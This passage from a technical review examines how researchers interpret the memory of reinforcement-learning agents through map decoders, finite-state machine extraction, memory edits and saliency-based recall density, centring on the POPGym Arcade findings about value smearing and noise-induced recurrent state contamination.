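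They then tested whether the memory contains something like a map. After an agent reached its target, they copied its final memory into a second agent, which started from the same point as the first and had been trained to use such memories. Path efficiency, which is 100% if the agent always succeeds by the shortest path, rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. The second agent cut out detours, and it did equally well when it had to travel from the target back to the start.

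Only part of that gain came from the memory. Second agents that received an empty memory, or one from an untrained network led along the same path, were about 13 points less efficient than those that received the real memory. Their efficiency was around 72%, so roughly 9 of the 22 points must have another cause, such as the second agent's own training. The other 13 points are still a large effect. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, so the useful content came from training, unlike in MemoryS13.

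Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the final memory. Its drawings overlapped the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings made from an untrained network's memory. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched. Part of the drawing must therefore come from what the decoder had learned about houses.

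Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. Its errors were larger for detours that had looped back on themselves. This suggests that the memory drops such detours, which a saliency map couldn't have shown.

But neither the floor plan nor the transplant shows that the original agent navigates by a map, because the decoder and the second agent were both trained to extract what they needed. Cutting the original agent's history showed that it depends on old observations, and the decoders showed that its memory contains information about the layout. The missing test is to edit the layout in memory, for example by removing a wall, and see whether the same agent tries to walk through that wall.

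### Reducing the memory to a finite set of states

Probes only find facts that somebody thought to look for. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead turned the whole policy into a Moore machine. This is a list of states, each with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and observation. The steps are:

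1. Record many games, including the recurrent state and the image encoder's output at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. One handles recurrent states and the other encoded images. Each unit in the compressed layer can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both into the policy. If it plays worse, train it to match the original policy's action probabilities.
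4. Play again, and list every combination of compressed values that occurs and every transition between them.
5. Merge states and observations wherever this doesn't change the machine's behaviour on the recorded transitions.

On three artificial tasks with known answers, 11 of 12 attempts recovered the smallest correct machine. Atari games were harder. In Breakout, the original policy scored 773, but the machines scored 377 to 423. After clearing the first board, the machines did not press the fire button, which is required to continue. This moment is rare in the recordings, so the autoencoders had not learned to reconstruct it well. Comparing an extracted machine's score with the network's should therefore be the first check.

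For Pong, the smallest machine had 3 states and 10 observation symbols, and each symbol led to the same state whatever the previous state was. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. But their Atari games had no randomness, so a policy that always picks its highest-scoring action would play the same game every time. Before merging, their Pong machines had around 380 states and nearly as many observation symbols. Most symbols must therefore have occurred in very few states, leaving the transition table blank for the others. The merging step can fill those blanks with whatever makes the machine smaller. The merged machine would reproduce the recorded games, but not necessarily in the way the network played them.

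*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, although it uses it to make a different point. One Pong machine in the paper had 383 states before merging, and its next state never depended on the observation. After merging, it had 3 states, and the next state did depend on the observation. Both versions score 21, although the first seems not to use the screen and the second seems to need no memory.

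Danesh and colleagues object to merging because it groups situations that look completely different to a person. They start from the large machine and look for decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent sees. Another Pong machine had one key decision point, at the start of each round. They compared frames that led to different branches, using integrated gradients with one frame as the baseline for the other. The ball's region and the tips of the paddles stood out, and they found that the ball starts in a very slightly different place in even and odd rounds. When they forced the machine to take the same branch every time, it still scored 21.

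Every decision point could be removed from the machines for all seven Atari games without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. A saliency map that highlights the ball in Pong would be correct, since the policy's choice depends on it, but the choice makes no difference to winning. Observations matter more when starting positions are random. Machines for CartPole kept two decision points, and those for Lunar Lander kept 184 and 230. The method also works less well in Atari games with random elements, where different episodes produced mostly different states and the machines were no longer easy to read.

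### Plotting the units

The simplest way to look at a memory is to plot its units over time and compare them with what happens in the game. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built a tool for this, *DRLViz*, and showed it to three experts. Their agent had a memory of 128 units and had to collect four items in a fixed order in a 3D game. The tool draws the units as a heat map, with one row per unit and one column per step, next to the agent's view, position and actions.

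The experts found several units that looked like flags. One expert noticed two units that became active around the time the agent collected a health pack, and thought they recorded the pickup. But they switched on four steps before it, so they could equally have signalled that the agent was about to reach the pack. Another expert thought a unit recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour, but had to revise this because in other episodes the unit also seemed to respond to the red armour.

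Some matches will occur by chance. If each of the 128 units switched once, at a random moment in a 525-step episode, between two and three of them would on average switch within five steps of any given event. Jaunet and colleagues treat the experts' findings as hypotheses. A good first test is to write down what a unit should do in ten new episodes before looking at them. A fact spread thinly over many units may also not stand out in any row of the plots. One expert saw the agent return to the same dead end and concluded that the dead end wasn't in its memory, but it could have been there without affecting the policy.

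### Editing part of the memory

Swapping the whole recurrent state tests everything in it at once. An edit changes only the part that supposedly holds a particular fact. If $v$ is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove that part of the state with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

and then let the game continue. As with artificial changes to a frame, the usual problem is that $h'$ may be a state the network never reaches by itself. *Reading the Room* (2026) studied this kind of edit in a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Besides removing or adding to the component along $v$, it replaced the component with one from another real state. It also compared the effects with a distribution of control results instead of a single one. This is wise, given how widely the random edits varied in Sokoban.

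It also helps to edit everything in the memory except the supposed content. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) took a recurrent policy's memory after it had settled on a solution and inserted it at the start of new episodes. The typical time to settle fell from about 250 steps to 50. Keeping only the directions that an earlier analysis had picked out, and randomising the rest, left it at 50. Randomising the picked directions and keeping the rest brought it back to about 250. Together, the last two results show that those directions were both sufficient and necessary for the gain.

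### Following one cue through the memory

The following example is an illustration with a made-up memory, not a result from a trained agent. An agent sees a blue or red signal on frame 1, walks down a grey corridor, and on step 20 has to turn left for blue or right for red. Let the colour $s_t$ be 1 for blue, −1 for red and 0 for grey. The memory has two units, $p$ and $q$, which both start at 0 and update like a MinGRU:

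$$p_t=(1-u_t)\,p_{t-1}+u_t s_t,\qquad q_t=(1-u_t)\,q_{t-1}+u_t s_t$$

The gate $u_t$ is 0.9 at the entrance and 0.01 in the corridor, whatever the signal's colour. By step 20, both units are at 0.74 after a blue signal and −0.74 after a red one. The preference for left over right is $4p$, so the policy never uses $q$.

The first step is to compute the saliency map. The gradient of the preference with respect to the colour is 2.97 for frame 1 and at most 0.04 for any other frame, so frame 1 accounts for 81% of the total. This identifies the frame, but a real map wouldn't show whether the memory kept the colour or something else, such as the brightness of the signal.

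Next, one trains separate probes to predict the colour from each of $p$, $q$ and the current image on step 20. The probes on $p$ and $q$ are always right, while the probe on the image does no better than chance because the corridor looks the same in both cases. The colour is therefore in memory, but the probes can't show which copy the policy uses.

To find out, one takes a game with a blue signal and replaces parts of the memory with their values from a game with a red signal:

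| Replaced part | Preference for left | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.97 | Left |
| $q$ | 2.97 | Left |
| $p$ | −2.97 | Right |
| Both | −2.97 | Right |

Only replacing $p$ makes a difference. A probe that reads both units would probably give them equal weight, so an edit along its direction would change both and reverse the turn. One could easily conclude from this that the policy uses everything the probe found.

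In a real network, the colour won't sit neatly in one unit, so the edit has to use the probe's direction:

$$h'=h+\big((h_{\text{red}}-h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $h$ comes from the blue game and $h_{\text{red}}$ from a red game in which the agent has taken the same steps. The agent should now turn right, and the reverse edit in a red game should make it turn left. The turn should stay the same if the component comes from another blue game, and also under most edits of the same size in random directions. If swapping the entire memory reverses the turn but the edit doesn't, the policy probably reads the colour from a part of the memory that the probe didn't use.

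## What the maps show when the past should not matter

On the open Battleship board, a good policy could ignore every earlier frame. Wang and colleagues found that networks with memory still depend on earlier frames, both on this board and in the other games they studied.

### Ten games and their twins

POPGym Arcade contains ten small games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version, which Wang and colleagues call twins. Twins have the same rules, rewards, actions and image format, and differ only in what the image shows, so a researcher can train the same network with the same settings on both and attribute any difference in score to the hidden information.

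| Game | Task | Hidden in the partially observable twin |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEncode | Repeat a series of cards in reverse order | Cards shown earlier |
| Battleship | Find and hit all ships | Markers away from the cursor |
| Breakout | Bounce a ball against blocks | The ball on its way down, and the tail that shows its velocity |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | Cart and pole after the first step, leaving arrows for their speeds |
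| Count Recall | Count how often a card has appeared | Cards shown earlier |
| MineSweeper | Uncover all tiles without mines | Tiles away from the cursor |
| Navigator | Reach a treasure and avoid explosives | Treasure and explosives after the first step |
| NoisyPole | CartPole with random disturbances | Same as in CartPole |
| Skittles | Dodge falling blocks | Each block on about half of the steps |
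| Tetris | Fill rows with falling blocks | Blocks that have landed |

As in Battleship, the past images and actions from the hidden version of a game are enough to reconstruct the open version. The only exception is Skittles, where a block has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of staying invisible for its whole fall.

Wang and colleagues trained seven memory models: a GRU, a MinGRU, an LRU, a transformer, a linear transformer (which keeps a running sum instead of a window of past steps), a Gated Delta Network (GDN) and a Test-Time Training (TTT) model, whose memory is a set of network weights that it adjusts at every step. They also trained a memory-free network for comparison. Training all eight networks on ten games, with three difficulty levels, two twin versions of each game and five random seeds, took 2,400 runs. That many runs would be hard to complete if the games didn't run on the same graphics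 processor as the networks.

The main training algorithm was PQN, a simplified form of Q-learning. It learns from current play, without a stored pool of old experience or a second, slowly updated copy of the network. Every network with a memory had the skip connection described earlier.

### Two ways to lose points

Wang and colleagues split each network's score into two parts. The Observability Gap is how much the network's average return falls when the game hides information. The Memory Bias is how much a network with memory differs from the memory-free network on the open games, where memory isn't needed. If $R^m$ is the return of the network with memory and $R^0$ that of the memory-free one, then

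$$\text{Gap}=R^m_{\text{open}}-R^m_{\text{hidden}},\qquad \text{Bias}=R^m_{\text{open}}-R^0_{\text{open}}$$

Combining the two gives

$$R^m_{\text{hidden}}=R^0_{\text{open}}+\text{Bias}-\text{Gap}$$

The table below applies this to five of the memory models. The numbers are averages over all games and difficulties, calculated from the returns that Wang and colleagues list. Returns for Battleship, Breakout, MineSweeper, Navigator and Tetris lie between −1 and 1 and are rescaled here to between 0 and 1.

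| Network | Memory-free return, open games | Bias | Gap | Return, hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| MinGRU | 0.67 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| GDN | 0.67 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| TTT | 0.67 | −0.26 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Transformer | 0.67 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| No memory | 0.67 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The GDN and the MinGRU have almost the same return on the hidden games (0.469 and 0.471), so they would look equal on a benchmark with only hidden games. But their Gaps and Biases each differ by about 0.09, and these differences cancel out. The MinGRU's return drops more when information is hidden, so it would make sense to look at what it fails to retain. The GDN already does badly when nothing is hidden, which suggests a problem with training.

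A small Gap can mean that a model scores poorly on both versions, as the TTT model does, which has the smallest Gap. On AutoEncode, there is almost no Gap because every network in the table scores about 0.25 whether or not the cards are visible, roughly what guessing among four suits would give. Five human players averaged 0.79 on the easy open version, so the networks had not learned to read an answer shown on the screen.

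Tetris distorts the Bias because all seven memory models score close to −1 on both versions of the game, while the memory-free network reaches −0.23 on the easy version. Without Tetris, the LRU's Bias rises from −0.01 to 0.02, so it does slightly better than the memory-free network on the other nine games.

The Bias can also reflect poorly chosen settings. Wang and colleagues picked one set of training settings by testing the memory-free network, the MinGRU, the LRU and the linear transformer on six of the games. The transformer, the GDN and the TTT model weren't part of this search, and they have the three worst Biases in the table. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to tune each model separately. Some of the GDN's −0.15 might therefore disappear with better settings.

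### Bright frames on open boards

The scores show that adding a memory can hurt, but not whether the networks use it, so Wang and colleagues drew saliency maps. One map in the first version of their paper, from March 2025, covers an LRU agent on the open Battleship board. The Q values on frame 9 depended on all the earlier cursor positions, and they depended more on the hit marker in frames 2 and 4 than on the one in frame 9. The map for the hidden board looked similar but had fewer bright pixels, even though that is the board where the agent needs its memory.

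The recall density, each frame's average share of the total gradient behind a decision, shows the same tendency over several episodes. Wang and colleagues found it spread over the full episode in every open game, including CartPole. The 2026 version plots it separately for five memory models. Even for the LRU, which they cite as among the best, much of the density falls on old frames.

This doesn't seem to be specific to PQN. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with PPO on the easy games and found that the policy's logits also depended on old frames, an effect they call policy smearing. They also tested three games with DQN, an older form of Q-learning that, unlike PQN, uses a pool of stored experience. Old frames were again bright in the maps for open Battleship, with both an LRU and a linear transformer.

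One possible explanation was the way Q-learning estimates distant rewards. It bases each estimate partly on the network's own estimate for the next step, so errors can spread between steps. To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so the network had to predict only the immediate reward. Its map for open CartPole still highlighted old frames.

However, CartPole is a poor game for this test. In the usual version, the agent gets the same reward on every step until the pole falls. If the arcade version works the same way, the correct prediction is almost constant, and both past and current frames should have gradients close to zero. A map would then mostly show noise made visible by the brightness scale. Open Battleship would be better, because its immediate reward depends on whether the agent fires and what the tile under the cursor looks like.

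### From ignoring the Markov property to value smearing

The paper's interpretation has changed more between versions than its measurements have. In March 2025, Wang and colleagues concluded that memory models "ignore the Markov property", which in open games means that the current observation is sufficient. They wrote that they could not explain why.

They also had a stranger result to explain. On the seven games they had at the time, the networks with memory did better when information was hidden:

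| Network | Open games | Hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| MinGRU | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| LRU | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The researchers first suspected that hiding information made the agents' policies change more during training, which led the agents to explore more, but a test didn't support this. They then suggested that open games are difficult for networks with memory because these networks search through a much larger set of possible policies.

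The result has not held up on average. In the 2026 returns, which cover ten games and use five seeds instead of three, both the LRU and the MinGRU do better on the open games. Battleship is still an exception. Hiding the markers raises the LRU's return from 0.56 to 0.64 on the medium board and from 0.47 to 0.60 on the hard board.

In a revised version, Wang and colleagues argued that agents with long-term memory learn brittle policies and that a single abnormal observation can "poison" the recurrent state. In the 2026 version, they describe the same findings as value smearing, saying that value functions "smear credit over irrelevant history", and they use the term contamination instead of poisoning.

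The new name is more precise because it refers to the value estimates, which most of the maps measure. The Markov property only guarantees that a good policy without memory exists and doesn't forbid a network to use the past, so "ignoring the Markov property" wrongly suggests that the networks break a rule. "Credit" still goes a little beyond the evidence, since a gradient measures how sensitive an estimate is to a frame, and a network can be sensitive to an old frame and still estimate the reward correctly.

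### One noisy frame

Recurrent state contamination is a lasting change in an agent's decisions caused by something abnormal in its memory. To demonstrate it, Wang and colleagues recorded a game of CartPole played by an agent with an LRU. They added random noise to one image, ran the recording through the network again and compared the later Q values. All the other images stayed the same, so any change after the noisy image had to come from the memory.

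The Q values changed, and so did the action with the highest one. In the 2026 version, the noise changed the chosen action 50 and 100 steps later. In an example from the earlier version, it changed the action after 50 steps, but after 100 steps it only pushed the Q values below zero without changing the choice. These are single recorded games, so we can't tell from them how often the choice changes. Wang and colleagues found similar effects with PPO, using an LRU and a GRU, and with DQN and a linear transformer.

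The noise is very strong, with a standard deviation of 1 on pixel values that lie between 0 and 1. Unless the code clips the result, more than 60% of the values in the noisy image fall outside the range that the game can display. A camera fault might produce images like this in a robot, but they are an extreme example of unfamiliar input. The shuffling test is more interesting because it leaves each image intact, and it also changed later choices.

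Both tests use fixed recordings, so they don't show whether a real agent would recover. Comparing scores from live games with and without the noisy frame would show how much the contamination lowers them.

The changed actions may also matter less than they seem to. When a pole is almost upright, pushing left and pushing right can be nearly equally good, so a small shift in the Q values is enough to change the action. The gap between the two highest Q values before the noise was added would show whether the original action was clearly better or only slightly better by the network's estimate.

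### Is it a mistake to use redundant frames?

Suppose a miss at B3 has been visible on the open board since step 6. A policy that reads the marker from the current image and a policy that averages it over the last 35 images will estimate the same future reward. The second policy's saliency map is bright on old frames, but the policy makes no mistakes in normal play because those frames agree with the current one. Training therefore does not pressure the policy to stop depending on them.

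Given the current board and tile, future reward doesn't depend on old cursor positions. If two agents reach the same tile on identical boards by different routes and their Q values differ, at least one estimate is wrong. The saliency map can't show whether the Q values differ, since the network may depend on several old positions in ways that cancel out in real games.

One can test this with the pair of games suggested earlier, in which the agent fires at the same two tiles in opposite orders. With a few extra moves, both games can reach the same board and cursor position on the same step. The correct Q values are then the same in both games, so any difference between the agent's Q values is an error, measured in units of reward.

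The scores provide some indirect evidence that smearing can occur without noticeably lowering performance. If it did serious harm in normal play, the LRU should score worse than the memory-free network on open games. Excluding Tetris, the LRU scores slightly better on average, even though its recall density is spread over old frames. The negative Biases of other networks may have a different cause, such as unsuitable training settings.

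In at least one of the open games, the past may not be irrelevant at all. These are the average returns on open NoisyPole:

| Difficulty | No memory | Lowest of the seven memory models | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Every memory model beats the memory-free network at every difficulty. This includes the TTT model, which does badly on most other games. It would be odd for memory to help this consistently if the current image contained everything the agent needs. The image may not show the state accurately enough, and earlier images may help the agent filter out the noise. Differences in training could also explain the result, but until someone rules out noise filtering, bright old frames in NoisyPole shouldn't count as smearing.

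Ordinary CartPole may have a milder version of this problem. The image shows speeds as arrows, and at 128 pixels across it can't distinguish very similar speeds. On the hard version, the LRU scores 0.97 and the memory-free network 0.95, a difference too small to conclude much from. But the contamination tests and the zero-discount test use CartPole, so it's worth checking whether the current image determines the speeds precisely. Battleship is a cleaner case because its markers have only a few possible values and the image shows them exactly.

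### What an untrained network would show

Wang and colleagues don't compare their recall densities with those of networks with random weights, so some of the spread may come from the architecture rather than from training.

Take, for example, a linear memory that keeps 99% of its content at each step and has no skip connection. In an episode of 100 observations, the gradient is divided as follows:

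| Part of the episode | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|
| First third | 24% |
| Middle third | 32% |
| Last third | 44% |

There is plenty of smearing here, even though the 99% is only a starting value. Wang and colleagues note in their first version that state-space models, which include the LRU, have no built-in preference for recent observations. The spread might therefore mean that nothing in training pushed the network to forget old frames, rather than that it learned to rely on them.

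An old frame affects a deployed agent whether the spread was there before training or training created it, but the remedy depends on which is true. If the spread was there from the start, initializing the memory to forget quickly may be enough to prevent it. If training created it, the same network will probably develop it again. Plotting the density at several points during training, starting before the first update, would distinguish the two cases.

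### Many small gradients

The recall density lets many tiny gradients add up to a large share, but this can't explain all of the findings. In the March 2025 map, which compares individual frames, the hit marker has more influence in frames 2 and 4 than in frame 9. The 2026 map for Battleship uses the L2 norm, which makes weak gradients less visible, and Wang and colleagues report that it shows the same reliance on old frames. So the LRU seems to depend strongly on particular old frames in open Battleship. For games where only the recall density is available, the spread could consist mostly of weak background gradients.

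Alongside the density, it would be useful to report how much the Q values change when the old frames are replaced with frames from another real game that led to the same board. This change can be compared with the reward for a hit, which gives it a natural scale that a share of the gradient lacks.

### Does smearing make the agent fragile?

In an open game, a policy that used only the current image would be unaffected by a noisy frame as soon as the next image arrived, so contamination is possible only if the policy depends on its memory in some way. But a network with more smearing isn't necessarily easier to contaminate, because the gradients describe tiny changes to normal frames and the noise is a huge change.

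The saturated neuron from earlier, for example, would show no smearing, yet one large input can permanently flip the bit it stores. Conversely, a network could spread small gradients over hundreds of frames and hardly react when noise replaces one of those frames.

How a memory stores new content probably matters as well. The LRU multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix and adds the result to its state, so an image that produces ten times the normal output adds ten times the normal amount to the state. The MinGRU passes new content through a tanh, so one image can't push an entry of the state beyond 1 or −1. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the GRU has the same kind of limit and Wang and colleagues still contaminated one trained with PPO.

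An agent on the hidden board has to remember old frames, so corrupting one of them can also change its later decisions. Any agent with a memory will be somewhat vulnerable in this way. The vulnerability that remains when the agent doesn't need its memory is avoidable, so it would help to run the noise test on both twins and compare the results.

One could test whether smearing causes the fragility by training networks with a penalty on the gradients of old frames in open games. If the penalty reduces smearing and the same noisy frame then changes fewer decisions, with scores about as high as before, that would be good evidence that it does. If the decisions change just as often, the two problems are separate. An easier first step is to plot smearing against the share of changed decisions for all the networks that Wang and colleagues have already trained.

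In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers call the noise experiment a proof of concept rather than a rigorous analysis, and note that results may differ on more complex problems. They suggest limiting the context, because a transformer or a policy that sees only the last few frames would eventually drop the abnormal image. The transformer in their study might therefore be harder to contaminate, but it also has the lowest return on the hidden games among the networks in the table above.

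Wang and colleagues also warn against just penalising large weights, a common way to simplify networks. In a MinGRU, this pushes the weights that control the gate towards zero, and so the gate towards 0.5 for every image. They say old frames would then last longer, which is true for an entry that would normally lose more than half its content at each step. But an entry with a gate of 0.01, which keeps 99% of its content at each step, would forget much sooner. The bigger problem may be that a gate fixed at 0.5 can't respond to what the image shows.

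### Learning to forget

A possible remedy is a memory that learns when to discard old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov et al., 2026) tests how well agents can do this. In its Endless T-Maze, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor that indicates whether to turn left or right at the end. After the turn, a new corridor begins with a new signal, and the old signal no longer matters. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one.

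They compared an LSTM with three other memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) lets old information fade by a fixed rule. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) adjusts which parts of its memory to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is the gated transformer that Parisotto and colleagues developed. The table gives the success rates for corridors of 10 steps, or of random lengths up to 10, averaged over ten training runs:

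| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Fixed | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Fixed | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Random | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The LSTM clearly performs best when corridor lengths vary. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute this to its forget gate, which can learn to erase memory depending on what the agent sees. The GTrXL results are weak evidence about forgetting, because the GTrXL also failed with a single corridor, where there is nothing to forget. Shchendrigin and colleagues think it struggled with the sparse rewards.

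To test their explanation, they compared the LSTM with a GRU, which has fewer gates, and with a plain recurrent network, which has none. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU coped with different numbers of corridors, but was worse than the LSTM when the corridor length changed between training and testing. This supports the idea that gates help. However, they used only fixed corridor lengths, where FFM also does well without a learned gate. Repeating the comparison with random lengths would test the forget gate where the LSTM has its biggest advantage.

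In the other task, Color-Cubes, the agent has to find cubes of a given colour on a grid while other cubes jump to new positions. It must update some facts and retain the rest, so forgetting everything is not enough. With three cubes, every agent had a success rate of zero. In the easiest version, with one cube and nothing to update, the LSTM agent succeeded only 52% of the time, while agents with the other three memories always succeeded.

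Shchendrigin and colleagues measured success rates, not smearing, and an agent can always choose correctly while still depending on old signals. Suppose left is 1 and right is −1, and the agent's preference for turning left is

$$1.0\,c_n+0.3\,c_{n-1}+0.2\,c_{n-2}+0.1\,c_{n-3}$$

where $c_n$ is the latest signal. The three old signals add up to at most 0.6, so they can never outvote the latest one. The agent always turns the right way, but 37.5% of its absolute gradient falls on signals that no longer matter.

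A learned gate also may not be enough. The GRU and the MinGRU in Wang and colleagues' study both have one, but their recall densities on the open games are still spread over old frames. In the Endless T-Maze, an old signal contradicts the new one about half of the time, so an agent that relies on it too much loses reward and learns to forget it. On the open Battleship board, an old marker almost never contradicts the current image, so a gate that could erase the marker gets no training signal to do so.

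The two approaches would be easy to combine, because the Endless T-Maze is partially observable and has a known right answer. At each junction, only the latest signal should matter. A saliency map of the trained LSTM would show whether it erases older signals or gives them too little weight to change the turn. One could confirm the result by flipping an old signal in the recording and checking whether the LSTM's preference between turns shifts.
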